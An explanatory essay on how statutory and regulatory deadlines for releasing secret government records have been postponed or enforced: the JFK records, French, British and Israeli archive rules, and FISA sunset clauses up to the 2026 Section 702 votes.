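Clinton, Bush and Obama could each put off the 25-year deadline by signing a new order, because the deadline came from an order. Congress had already written a stricter deadline into law for the government's records on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. A 1992 act gave the government 25 years to open all of them. An independent board would review the disputed records first, and after 25 years only the President could keep anything closed. Some of the records still came out more than seven years late.

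### What the Act required

Congress passed the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*, and George H. W. Bush signed it on 26 October 1992. Thirty years of secrecy had led the public to believe the government had something to hide, according to *The Problem of Secrecy and the Solution of the JFK Act*, a chapter of the Assassination Records Review Board's final report. Congress partly blamed Reagan's 1982 order, which had abolished the declassification schedules. It also noted that without the act, the files of its own investigating committees would stay closed until at least 2029.

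Each government office had 300 days to find its records on the assassination, release what it could and organise the rest for the board. The Act overrides almost any other law that would block a release, with exceptions for tax returns and for papers donated to the government on condition of restricted access. Releasing court-sealed or grand jury material still requires a judge's order.

To withhold anything, an office needed "clear and convincing evidence" that release would put a living informant at substantial risk of harm, seriously invade someone's privacy, compromise a promise of confidentiality, reveal current methods of guarding officials, or gravely threaten defence, intelligence or foreign relations. Except in the case of informants, the harm also had to outweigh the public interest in disclosure.

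### The Review Board

The Assassination Records Review Board had five members. The President chose them after considering names from associations of historians, archivists and lawyers, and the Senate confirmed them. Nobody who worked for the government or had taken part in an earlier inquiry into the assassination could serve. The President could dismiss a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the member could challenge the dismissal in court. The interagency panel that rules on exemptions from the 25-year rule lacks this independence.

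The board could order an office to hand over records, look at anything else it thought relevant, and demand a written account of any record the office had destroyed. It could also ask the Attorney General to subpoena private persons. The board had to order a record's release unless an agency gave clear and convincing evidence for postponing it. When the board agreed to a postponement, it had to look for a way to release the rest of the document, or at least a summary, and recommend a date or event after which the withheld part could be released.

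If the board ruled against an agency, the agency could appeal only to the President, who had to decide personally. He had 30 days to overrule the board and had to explain his decision in an unclassified document. If he did nothing, the board's decision presumably stood. Under Obama's order, an unanswered appeal instead keeps the contested decision from taking effect.

Congress nearly undid this design with a badly written time limit. The board's two-year term, with an optional third year, began the day the Act became law, but the board did not exist until 1994. Congress passed an extension that October, listed in Justia's copy of the federal code, and the board worked until 30 September 1998.

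The National Archives' collection holds about five million pages in more than 300,000 documents. According to the Archives' *JFK Assassination Records Processing Project* (2017), about 88 percent was open in full, 11 percent open in part and 1 percent closed. Under pass/fail review, all of the remaining 12 percent would have stayed closed. The board wasn't responsible for all of the 88 percent, since the Act also made agencies release whatever they didn't dispute, and some of the records were public before 1992.

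The board had approved the withholding of everything that was still closed. It had also defined relevant records broadly, so the Archives expected much of the remaining material to have little to do with the assassination.

### October 2017

Every record was due to open in full on 26 October 2017 unless the President certified that an "identifiable harm" to defence, intelligence, law enforcement or foreign relations made further postponement necessary and outweighed the public interest. This test was looser than the board's because the Act did not require clear and convincing evidence from the President or limit how long he could postpone release. By then, the board no longer existed to examine the agencies' claims before they reached him.

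Agencies and the Archivist were supposed to review the closed records periodically in the meantime. But the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records* page also gives 88 percent as the share open in full since the late 1990s, so nineteen years of review can't have opened much.

In 2014 the Archives assigned four archivists to prepare the remaining records and warned agencies that everything would come out unless they won an appeal to the President. It released 3,810 documents in July 2017. On the day of the deadline, the Associated Press (2017) reported, Donald Trump gave in to appeals from the CIA and the FBI and put the documents they were worried about under a six-month review. The National Archives (2017) posted 2,891 documents that evening. According to WhoWhatWhy's *Trump Delays JFK Files, Releases Some* (2017), this was less than a tenth of the number expected and included only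 52 of about 3,100 documents the public had never seen, although the agencies "have had 25 years to prepare for this day."

The table shows the five postponements. The number still closed in October 2017 is an estimate from WhoWhatWhy's figures, and the exact counts come from the Archives.

| Date | New release date | Documents posted | Still closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 (Trump) | April 2018 | 2,891 | About 27,000, in part or in full |
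| April 2018 (Trump) | October 2021 | About 19,000 | 15,834 in part, 520 in full |
| October 2021 (Biden) | December 2022 | 1,491, that December | 14,236 in part, 515 in full |
| December 2022 (Biden) | June 2023 | 13,173 | Thousands in part, 515 in full |
| June 2023 (Biden) | None | 2,672, since mid-April | Thousands in part |

The number of documents posted far exceeds the number the collection had left to release, because the Archives reposted many of them each time an agency withdrew another redaction. In the six months after the first postponement, for example, it posted 28,172 documents in four batches before the large April 2018 batch.

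The original deadline had a considerable effect even though Trump postponed it. Between July 2017 and April 2018, the Archives released in full 13,371 documents, or 45 percent of the about 29,700 that had been closed in part or in full. The National Archives' *New Group of JFK Assassination Documents Available to the Public* (2018) reports that no document subject to the deadline was still closed in full. The 520 documents that were still closed in full came under the exceptions for tax, court and donated papers.

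### The review of each redaction

Agencies had three and a half years to prepare for the next deadline. The CIA and the FBI had created most of the documents that were still partly withheld, according to Just Security's *Federal Agencies Face April Deadline on Secret JFK Files*. Four days before the deadline, Biden postponed it again. KION's *White House further postpones disclosure of JFK assassination documents, citing Covid* reports that he blamed the pandemic in his memorandum for slowing the reviews. The Archives released 1,491 documents in full that December, fewer than a tenth of those still redacted.

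But Biden also ordered a review of every remaining redaction, in the White House's *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies* (2021). An agency could keep a redaction only for "the strongest possible reasons". Its head had to sign a public letter defending the redactions, and the agency had to list its reasons for each record in an index.

According to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records Processing Project* (2022), Archives staff then checked each redaction and consulted the department responsible for the kind of harm the agency feared, such as the State Department for foreign relations. If the Archives disagreed with a redaction, the agency had to withdraw it or ask the President to decide. This procedure was closer to the board's than any since 1998, although the Archives could not order a release.

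In December 2022 the National Archives (2022) posted 13,173 documents with newly released information. A year earlier, 14,236 documents had been partly withheld, so agencies seem to have released more text in over nine out of ten, though some of these changes may have been a single word. Still, agencies had asked both Trump and Biden to approve those redactions. ABC News' *Trove of JFK assassination records released by National Archives* reported that over 97 percent of the collection was now publicly available, while Biden held back the rest until the following June.

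### Transparency plans and the lawsuit

To keep anything closed after that, an agency had to file a transparency plan. The National Archives' *Agency Postponement Documentation* page describes the plan as a schedule of the dates by which the agency expects each record will no longer need to be secret. But agencies could also use an event instead of a date. The National Archives (2023) approved the plans and said that its declassification centre would release information "as specific identified harm dissipates". According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of JFK Releases 2025* (2025), five agencies wrote plans, including the National Archives, which therefore approved its own.

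A plan might, for instance, keep a source's name closed until the source dies. That condition is sensible, but the agency has blacked out the name, so an outsider can't tell whether the source has already died.

On 30 June 2023 Biden put the plans into effect and declared that no further presidential certification was needed. Each earlier postponement had ended on a date when a President would have to act again in public. Under the plans, a redaction could stay indefinitely without anyone having to approve it again.

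The Mary Ferrell Foundation, a private group that runs a large online archive of assassination records, had sued in October 2022 over the earlier postponements. In June 2023 it asked for an injunction against the plans. It also argued that the National Archives had inherited the board's duty to look for more records. The district judge refused an injunction in July 2023 and again in January 2024, according to the foundation's *JFK Records Lawsuit* page.

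In *Mary Ferrell Foundation, Inc. v. Biden*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal on 25 November 2024. The foundation accepted that events could trigger release but objected to withholding someone's name just because the person was alive. The judges replied that Biden had found a harm to national security and had not relied on the name alone. They also held that the Act's section on the 25-year deadline doesn't require periodic reviews afterwards, and that the board's duties ended when the board did. They deferred to the President on national security.

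The judges were deciding only whether the foundation was likely to win, and their decision is not a binding precedent. JFK Facts' *Court Ruling Begs the Question, Is the JFK Records Act Dead?* (2024), by critics of the secrecy, called the ruling another nail in the coffin of a strong law. The judges' reading of the postponement rules fits the text of the Act, which requires a presidential finding but doesn't specify when that finding expires. The drafting is more at fault than the judges, since Congress could have put a time limit on each certification.

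### The releases of 2025

After returning to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14176 on 23 January 2025, covering the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. The National Archives' *The President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection* page quotes the order's finding that it was in the national interest "to finally release all records related to these assassinations without delay."

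Trump gave the final instruction on 17 March, and the first files came out the next evening. AARC's *March 18, 2025 Release* (2025), a copy of the Archives' announcement, lists 32,000 pages at 7 p.m. and another 31,400 at 10:30. According to ODNI's *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released*, the release would total about 80,000 pages with no redactions. Fortune (2025) quoted Jefferson Morley, the foundation's vice president, who said two-thirds of the promised files were missing from the first day's release but called it "an encouraging start".

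More batches followed until 3 April, and another in January 2026. The Archives posted 2,709 documents, nearly 100,000 pages in total, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *State of the JFK Releases 2026* (2026). Most were previously released documents with their redactions removed. A handful still had redactions, including a CIA history of its Mexico City station. The tax, court and donated papers remained closed, including letters that Jacqueline Kennedy wrote to Lyndon Johnson after the assassination.

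Much of what agencies had withheld was the names of agents and operations, or the identities of foreign governments that had helped the CIA. The foundation calls the help from Britain and Mexico an open secret. Agencies had also withheld more substantial passages. In 1961 Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, complained to Kennedy that CIA officers under cover often made up half the staff of American embassies. The CIA kept the page and a half containing this complaint blacked out for 64 years. The foundation found no "smoking gun" about the murder.

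The speed of the release harmed people unconnected to any secret. Within days, newspapers reported that the files contained the Social Security numbers of living people, including former staff of congressional investigations. Archivists normally remove such details before releasing a declassified record. The 1992 Act let the board postpone a record's release to protect privacy, but privacy is not among the harms a President can certify to delay release beyond 25 years. Congress seems to have assumed that anyone with a privacy interest in 1992 would be dead or no longer concerned by 2017.

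The releases also cut short some of the litigation over the records. In August 2025 a magistrate judge dismissed another researcher's suit as moot because of Trump's order, according to the Justice Department's summary of *Bolin v. NARA* (2025). The Mary Ferrell Foundation says its challenge to the transparency plans is also effectively moot, as is its claim that a President has no power to postpone the release of Congress's records. As of April 2026 the foundation was still litigating over gaps in the Archives' index and the search for missing records.

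### The deadline and the President's choice

Agencies opened most of the documents released in full since 2017 before Trump's order. If the 2,709 documents posted in 2025 and 2026 were roughly what agencies still had to release, then more than four-fifths of the 29,700 documents closed in mid-2017 were already fully open. Agencies did little for nineteen years, then released documents in bulk around each date on which a President had to decide. The case for protecting old sources and methods had also weakened with age, but that gradual change can't explain why releases came in bursts.

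A comparison with the board's years needs some care, because the board started with all the records and left the hardest cases for later. It also approved redactions that look trivial now. But the board could read the files and reject redactions, and an agency that disagreed had to persuade the President within a month. Agencies faced no similar check until the Archives reviewed the redactions one at a time in 2022, which led to the largest concession since the original deadline.

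The search for records was also incomplete. In February 2025 the FBI announced that it had found about 2,400 more (AARP, 2025). The Act had given offices 300 days to find their records, but after 1998 nobody outside the agencies had the power to check whether they had finished.

The last documents were released because Trump chose to release them. When he signed the order, the transparency plans were in force, an appeals court had just declined to block them, and no law required him to act. In his first term, under the same statute, he had twice postponed releasing these records after appeals from the same agencies. The Act did make his choice easier to carry out, because the records were already in one collection and agencies were mostly withholding only particular words and passages.

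A President can have assassination records released even when no statute sets a date, as happened with the files on Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. In 2025 the Archives also released over 80,000 pages on Kennedy and almost a quarter of a million on King, though much of this material was already public in some form.

The records of the House Select Committee on Assassinations, which investigated the deaths of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. in the late 1970s, show what the 1992 Act added. The Act covered only the committee's Kennedy files, which are now almost entirely open. The King files were still classified in April 2026.

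## Archive deadlines in France, Britain and Israel

The last Kennedy records came out late even though Congress had set their release date by statute. France, Britain and Israel also base their release dates on archive laws, and officials in all three have found ways to keep records closed for longer. The French government added a condition that the law did not contain. British law lets ministers approve delays. Israel's prime minister extended the closure period at about the time it expired for the oldest secret records.

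### The French 50-year term

French public archives open "by right" after a term that depends on their contents. Papers whose release would harm national defence secrecy open 50 years after the date of the newest document in the file. The term is 100 years for papers whose release could endanger people named or easily identified in them. Information that would help someone design, make, use or locate weapons of mass destruction is never released. These terms are in article L. 213-2 of the heritage code and come from an archives law of 2008.

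France's penal code punishes an official who shows a classified document to an unauthorised person with up to seven years in prison and a fine of 100,000 euros. An official who does so through carelessness can face three years and 45,000 euros. An archivist who handed over a 50-year-old file was following the heritage code, but the penal code might still apply if nobody had cancelled the file's "secret" stamp.

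The 2011 edition of IGI 1300, the French government's rulebook for protecting defence secrets, required officials to declassify each document formally before anyone could consult it, even after 50 years. According to a deputy's question on the website of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, many archives ignored the requirement until early 2020, when they were ordered to apply it. A new edition that November kept the requirement. Staff then had to declassify papers physically, one at a time, according to another question from a deputy.

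Le Monde (2021) described a researcher who went to the defence ministry's historical service and was refused some of the stamped files he had come for, although the law had opened them. The heritage code opened files automatically at 50 years, but the instruction kept them closed unless someone acted. The Kyl-Lott amendment had the same effect on many American records.

### The ruling of July 2021

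In June 2020, archivists' and historians' associations, the Association Josette et Maurice Audin and about forty individuals asked the prime minister to withdraw the requirement. He did not answer, so that September they went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In January 2021 they challenged the new edition as well.

The challengers argued that only parliament could add a condition to the right of access. They also objected that the instruction set no deadline for declassifying a document and listed no grounds for refusing. The government replied that their arguments were unfounded and that striking the rule down immediately would do excessive harm to the public interest.

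At the hearing on 16 June 2021, Alexandre Lallet, the court's *rapporteur public* (a member who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide), recommended striking it down. In their press release, *Le rapporteur public du Conseil d'État désavoue le gouvernement*, the claimants called his words extremely severe (Collectif Accès aux archives publiques, 2021).

On 2 July 2021, the Conseil d'État ruled in *Association des archivistes français et autres* that a government instruction could not make declassification a condition of access to defence records. The heritage code opens those records at 50 or 100 years, even if nobody has declassified them. The judges did not need to consider the claimants' other arguments.

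### Records closed until an event

Four weeks later, on 30 July, a new law on terrorism and intelligence changed the heritage code. According to a chronology by the Ministère de la Culture (2021), the President had begun work on the law in March, so it was not simply a reply to the ruling.

Part of the law confirmed what the historians had won. The Service historique de la Défense's *Accès aux archives classifiées* (2021) explains that a classified document now loses its classification automatically on the day it becomes open to the public. The government told the Assemblée nationale that this rule would cover the overwhelming majority of classified papers, without anyone having to issue a formal decision or cancel the stamps.

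The law also extended the 50-year term for some subjects, whether or not the papers had been classified. One category covers papers on the technical characteristics of military installations, civil nuclear plants, large dams, embassies, consulates and prisons. These papers stay closed until a published act records that the site is no longer used for that purpose, according to the text in the Ministère de la Culture's *Un an d'actualités juridiques*.

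Another category is papers on the design and use of certain weapons, which stay closed while the armed forces still use those weapons. The defence minister names the weapons by order, and the first such order was the Ministère des armées' *Arrêté du 10 novembre 2021 désignant les matériels de guerre* (2021). Papers on the methods of intelligence services and on the nuclear deterrent stay closed until they lose their operational value.

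If the navy drew up plans for a fuel depot in 1975, they would have opened in 2025 under the old term. Under the new law, they can stay closed for as long as the navy uses the depot. If it leaves in 2040, the plans open only after someone publishes an act recording its departure. The law also refers to sites with "similar characteristics", so if the navy built six depots to one design, the plans for the first could stay closed until the navy had left all six. The navy or its ministry decides what happens and when at each step.

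Unlike a fixed date, a deadline that depends on a ministry publishing a notice leaves the timing to the ministry. The wait can be long even if nobody acts in bad faith, because a ministry that has left a depot gains nothing by hurrying to publish a notice that mainly helps historians.

An event is also harder for outsiders to check than a date. A historian can add 50 years to the date on a letter and complain if the archive still refuses it, but can't tell when a method of interception lost its operational value without knowing the method and whether anyone still uses it. The rule for buildings is easier to check because it depends on a published act. The American rule requires events that outsiders can verify, and loss of operational value would probably fail that test.

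The government has a good reason for tying release to events, which track the actual danger more closely than a date can. A drawing that shows a weak point in a dam, for example, can still be dangerous after 50 years. But the French law sets no maximum closure period. Gouffier-Cha (2021) made this point in *Amendement no CL107*, when explaining a change that deputies had worked out with the historians. Under his amendment, which the committee adopted, papers in these categories stay closed past 50 years only if their release would harm the interests the law protects. A plan of a barracks laundry should therefore open on time even if soldiers still use the barracks, although the people holding the plan are presumably the first to judge the harm.

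### The British move from 30 years to 20

British law sets a deadline for transferring records to the archives but not for opening them to the public. Under the Public Records Act 1958, departments must send records selected for permanent preservation to the National Archives at Kew, in London, by a set age. The limit was 30 years until 2013, when the government began lowering it to 20. To catch up, departments had to transfer two years' worth of records every year until 2022.

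The Foreign Office, now the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), has not kept up with the 20-year rule. Under its timetable, its most important files from 1995 and 1996 become ready for transfer in 2025 and 2026, when they are about 30 years old. It expects to finish reviewing the important files up to 2002 by the end of 2029, seven years late, and has extended that timetable at least once. It will start on the less important files, which date from 1983 onwards, only after that. The oldest will be 46 years old, and even the old 30-year rule would have required their transfer in 2013.

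### Permission to keep records

Section 3(4) of the Act allows the delay. A department may keep records past the deadline if it needs them "for administrative purposes" or if they ought to stay "for any other special reason", provided that the Secretary of State for culture approves. The guidance *Retention* (The National Archives, 2016) lists the accepted grounds, which include a backlog of records that the department has not yet appraised or checked for secrets. A British department may therefore give a shortage of reviewers as its reason on the form, which the American rule does not accept as an excuse.

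Permission to retain records usually lasts one to five years, or up to ten for security reasons. Departments must keep material still classified Secret or Top Secret, because the National Archives at Kew may not take it even as a closed file. People can still request retained papers under the Freedom of Information Act, except from the few bodies the Act does not cover, such as the intelligence agencies.

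Each application first goes to the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives, which has 18 members and a senior judge as its chair. The Council advises the Secretary of State, who makes the decision. The table gives the figures from the National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

| Applications to retain records | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by departments | 670 | 1,076 | 1,132 |
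| Queried by the Council | 257 | 209 | 306 |
| Accepted after clarification or changes | 236 | 179 | 201 |
| Withdrawn after a challenge | 10 | 23 | 9 |
| Still outstanding | 11 | 7 | 96 |

Over the three years, departments withdrew 42 of 2,878 applications, or about 1.5 percent. The Council may have more influence than that rate suggests, since it amended some of the applications it accepted, and departments that expect questions may ask for less time. The totals also don't show how many records each application covered. Still, the number of applications has risen by more than two-thirds in two years, and almost all succeed.

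The Council can make departments explain themselves but has no power to do more. In May 2025 the FCDO told the Council that the department risked failing to meet its statutory duties on records. The Council's chair wrote to the FCDO's most senior official and received a reply in September, but the Council said in its report for the year that it "remains concerned".

### The blanket approval for intelligence records

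Departments don't have to apply to the Council to retain most intelligence records. *The Security and Intelligence Instrument* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2021) approves the retention of all these records from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2031. It covers the records of the domestic service MI5, the foreign service MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ, as well as papers about these agencies held by other departments, including those on their budgets, buildings and recruitment. The bodies listed include the departments responsible for transport and farming, and the National Audit Office.

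Ministers have approved the retention of intelligence records in bulk since 1967. Trendall reports in *Government renews powers for long-term withholding of public records* that the first approval lasted 25 years, the second 20 and the third 10. By the time the fourth runs out, the exception will have been in force continuously for 64 years. The shorter terms do make ministers review it more often. According to the department's *Notes on the Security and Intelligence Instrument*, the approval permits retention but does not require it, and each body has to review what it keeps at least every ten years.

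Nobody outside the departments can check those reviews. Someone asked Britain's National Archives how many of the Cabinet Office and prime ministerial records held back under the approval it had since received. It replied that it did not know, because departments don't have to declare which records they keep (*Drafting and adoption of the Security and Intelligence Instrument*). The information regulator, the ICO, has said it is not its job to decide whether a department has properly held records back under the 1958 Act. The Advisory Council was consulted about the new approval as a whole, but it does not advise on what departments keep under it.

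Ministers have let several older bulk approvals for defence records expire, and MI5 and GCHQ have sent some of their records to the National Archives at Kew.

### The colonial files at Hanslope Park

The British system also depends on someone deciding that a file is a public record. As British colonies became independent, officials destroyed many papers and shipped others to London. A 1961 telegram told them not to leave the new governments anything that might embarrass Britain or expose police informers. In *The Migrated Archives* (Cary, 2011), the retired diplomat Anthony Cary investigated what had happened to the papers sent to London and counted about 8,800 files.

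Kenya asked for its files in 1967 and was told they belonged to Britain. It asked again in 1974 and in the early 1980s. Foreign Office staff knew in 1967 that most of the files concerned the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s, including collective punishment and detention camps. They feared that returning some would draw attention to the rest.

In 1982 the public archive said that such files were not British public records. Someone suggested looking at the question again in 1998. In 1994 the Foreign Office moved the boxes to Hanslope Park, its storage site, to save money. A year later a records official complained that 2,000 boxes were "gathering dust" where no researcher could see them, and listed destroying them among the options. By 2007 the public archive's staff at Kew were willing to let the Foreign Office destroy the files without asking again. One official objected that colleagues still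 used them regularly, and they survived.

Because nobody had settled the files' status, no deadline applied to them, and the department could not request permission to keep them. Cary blamed a shortage of staff, confusion about what the boxes contained, and senior managers who avoided a problem that could cause serious trouble. The files resemble American records that stay outside the 25-year rule because nobody has appraised them, but British officials had also discussed the files' awkward contents at the start.

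Kenyans who had been detained during the uprising sued the British government, and searches for their case uncovered the files in January 2011. The government promised to publish them. Hague (2014), the Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that the department had released nearly 20,000 files by November 2013, more than twice Cary's count. An independent historian oversaw the work.

In the inventory that followed, the department found about 600,000 more files outside its normal system, many of them of historical value. A contractor had first estimated 1.2 million. An audit in autumn 2014 found just under 170,000 more files that were overdue for review, many of them copies or routine paperwork, according to Hansard's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2015).

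The FCDO now says that all its non-standard files overdue for review are "legally retained under a Retention Instrument". Putting them under that instrument did not require anyone to open a file.

Documents can stay closed even after officials clear them for release. Declassified UK's *‘Mystery’ at Foreign Office over file hidden from media* (2025) reports that the government withheld a Downing Street document for up to six years after clearing it. The head of the Foreign Office's 49 sensitivity reviewers told a tribunal that it was "a little bit mysterious and regrettable". Declassified UK has an interest because it brought the case, but the admission came from the department's own witness.

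### Israel's 50, 70 and 90 years

Regulations under Israel's 1955 Archives Law set how long records stay closed. The army, Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) and Shin Bet (the domestic service) keep their own archives, which the State Archivist recognises as branches of the State Archives (State Comptroller of Israel, 2024). Less secret government papers generally open after 15 to 30 years.

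In 2010 the government raised the closure period for Israel's most secret papers from 50 years to 70. These include the papers of Mossad, Shin Bet, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Institute for Biological Research. MERIP's *Israel's Vanishing Files, Archival Deception and Paper Trails* reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the period to 90 years on 21 January 2019. The longer period also covers some military units that collect raw intelligence, but the full list of those units is classified.

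Under the original term, papers from 1948 would have been due for release in 1998. The first extension moved that to 2018 and the second to 2038. The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu expected to order secret papers be sealed until 2038* noted that the first of the most secret documents were due for release in 2018. A draft of the second extension appeared in October 2018, and Netanyahu signed it three weeks into 2019. The papers historians most wanted included documents on Deir Yassin, a village near Jerusalem where two Jewish paramilitary groups, the Irgun and Lehi, massacred Palestinian villagers in April 1948, a month before Israel was founded.

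The first extension, in 2010, seems to have legalised an existing delay. The earliest papers had reached 50 twelve years before, and the agencies had apparently opened nothing in the meantime. Their archives were still closed to the public in April 2019, according to *For the first time, procedures for public access to archives of intelligence* (2019) by the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research group that campaigns for open archives.

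In return for longer closure, the 2010 regulations required the agencies to write procedures for applying to see documents before the term was up. The State Archives posted those procedures only in 2019, after the second extension and a petition to the courts, and put them on an inner page of its website without an announcement. Akevot reports that the High Court left most of the agencies' archives closed in a case brought by the historian Shay Hazkani. The Shin Bet archive has since begun to offer a very limited service.

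There is a case for keeping records about agents closed for a long time. Someone recruited at 20 in 1948 would have been 90 in 2018, so the 70-year term already covered most of a source's life, and the second extension protects few living people. It might protect sources' families, or methods still in use. But France applies its 100-year term only to records that could endanger identifiable people, while Israel applies its 90-year term to everything the listed bodies hold.

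The prime minister appears to have faced little resistance inside the government. PRP Channel reports that he rejected a recommendation for a shorter extension from the archives council that advises him, but the site's account is garbled and is weak evidence on its own.

Shorter terms have not opened many files in Israel either. Akevot Institute's *Access to Israeli Government Archives* (2023) reports that 51,213 files, or 0.36 percent of holdings, were at least partly open in 2023 in one of the two government archives that serve the public. The 2026 edition found that the vast majority of files in both archives were still entirely closed. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020) found that the army's archive disclosed about 7,100 classified files a year between 2000 and 2016. If an archive opens files only after review, an expired term merely makes a file eligible for review.

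### Who can postpone, and who checks

| Rule | Who can postpone release | Who checks | When the postponement ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, ordinary defence papers | Parliament, by changing the law | The courts, if ministers go beyond the law | Open at 50 or 100 years |
| France, sites, weapons, methods and the deterrent | In effect, the body still using them | The courts, if a reader sues | When the use or value ends, with no maximum |
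| Britain, ordinary retention | The Secretary of State, at a department's request | The Advisory Council, which can only advise | Usually after one to five years, but renewable |
| Britain, intelligence records | The department, under the blanket approval | Nobody outside, record by record | End of 2031, unless renewed again |
| Israel, listed security bodies | The prime minister, by regulation | The High Court, on petition | At 90 years, after two extensions |

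Outsiders got a postponement reversed only in France. A statute set the 50-year term there, and the government had tried to get round it with an instruction, so the court had a clear law to enforce. Changing the term itself took a bill, which deputies could read and amend, and most defence papers kept the 50-year date. In Israel, and for each British approval, a postponement needed only one minister's signature.

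An end date on a postponement works best when whoever wants more time must persuade someone who can refuse. British departments must reapply when a permission expires, but the Council can only advise and rarely gets an application withdrawn. The blanket approvals for intelligence records have also all had end dates, but ministers have signed a new one each time.

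## Sunset clauses in security laws

A sunset clause is a provision in a statute that makes a law or power expire on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. By contrast, British ministers can renew the blanket approval for intelligence records with a signature.

In principle, sunset clauses are much like automatic declassification, since an agency loses a power or the secrecy of a record if nobody acts in time. But a declassified page stays in its box until an archivist processes it. An expired power needs no such processing, because officials can no longer get a judge to approve a request under it or make a company obey one.

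Two sets of additions to the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) have long histories of sunset clauses. FISA normally requires the government to show a special court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent.

### The PATRIOT Act powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes two of the Act's changes to FISA. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which let the government be less specific about the phone or place it would tap. Section 215 widened the range of business records the government could demand. In 2004 Congress added the "lone wolf" provision, which made it easier to get an order against a foreigner suspected of international terrorism.

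All three powers were temporary, and Congress renewed them several times (Congressional Research Service, 2020). They expired in 2015 before Congress had agreed on terms. The USA Freedom Act then restored them until 15 December 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Amendments to FISA Expiring on December 15 2019*).

In late 2019 Congress extended the three powers by three months, and on 15 March 2020 they lapsed. GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set To Resume Debate On FISA* (2020) attributes the lapse partly to lawmakers being busy with coronavirus relief. The Senate passed a bill that May to revive the powers with some reforms, but Holland & Knight's *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization Bill on May 27* called its prospects in the House unclear. The powers were still expired when Liu updated his report at the end of March 2021. Congress ran out of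 time and then failed to agree on terms for reviving them, and it doesn't seem to have decided that the country no longer needed them.

The lapse took effect without any agency having to act. In a letter to Senators Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee, the Justice Department quoted the sunset text, under which, from 15 March 2020, the affected sections "read as they read on October 25, 2001", the day before the PATRIOT Act became law. The government could still demand business records, but only under the older, narrower wording. Before the lapse, the records only had to be relevant to an authorised investigation. PCLOB, a federal board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism, had explained that after expiry the government would need specific facts giving reason to believe that the person the records concerned was a foreign power or its agent.

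The powers remain available, however, for investigations that began before the sunset date and for possible offences that took place before it. The FBI can presumably still request a roving wiretap in a case it opened in 2018 and never closed, or use the old powers in a new case about something that happened in 2019. The Congressional Research Service's description gives no end date for this exception, so it shrinks only as old cases close, and an inquiry into a terrorist organisation may stay open for decades.

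### Section 702 and its renewals

Section 702, a much larger power, lets intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a separate court order for each person. The surveillance court approves the government's general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can later search the collection for an American's messages without a warrant.

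The programme started under the Protect America Act, which Congress passed in August 2007 for 180 days and let expire in February 2008, five months before it enacted Section 702. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time with a new expiry date.

The record of these renewals shows both real review and routine. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) finds that debate tends to intensify as each expiration date approaches, and that Congress has generally changed the law through renewals. The 2018 renewal required the Attorney General to adopt rules for searching the data and limited what the FBI could search for. It also restricted "abouts" collection, in which an agency picks up messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from one. The 2024 renewal banned that practice, required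 yearly training for FBI staff who run searches, and added approval requirements for searches on politicians, journalists and religious groups.

But supporters of surveillance also used the 2024 deadline to expand it. The same Act widened the kinds of companies that must cooperate and added drug trafficking to the subjects the agencies may collect on. For almost two decades, lawmakers from both parties have failed to get the change they most wanted, a requirement for court approval before anyone searches the data for information about an American.

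FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to official figures in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community site anoni.net. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 wrote into law approval procedures the FBI already had, so the bureau may have made much of the cut before Congress required it, perhaps with the law's coming expiry in mind.

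### The votes of 2026

The 2024 renewal ran for only two years, to 20 April 2026. Donald Trump wanted another 18 months with no changes. The Los Angeles Times article *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that House leaders called members back late on 16 April, lost two attempts at a longer renewal, and agreed on ten extra days shortly after 2 a.m.

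| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | House | Five years, with modest changes | Blocked |
| 17 April | House | 18 months, no changes | Blocked |
| 17 April | Both | Until 30 April | Passed without a recorded vote |
| 29 April | House | Three years, with limited changes | Passed 235–191 |
| 30 April | House | 45 days, after the Senate passed it | Passed 261–111 |
| 5 June | Senate | Take up the House's three-year bill | Failed 47–52 |
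| 11 June | House | Short extension, no changes | Failed 198–218 |

The three-year bill would have required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' data and made deliberate misuse a crime. To win over Republican holdouts, Speaker Mike Johnson attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that the ban killed the bill in the Senate, which sent back the 45-day extension instead.

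In early June a compromise on renewing the law still seemed possible. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the President's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice.

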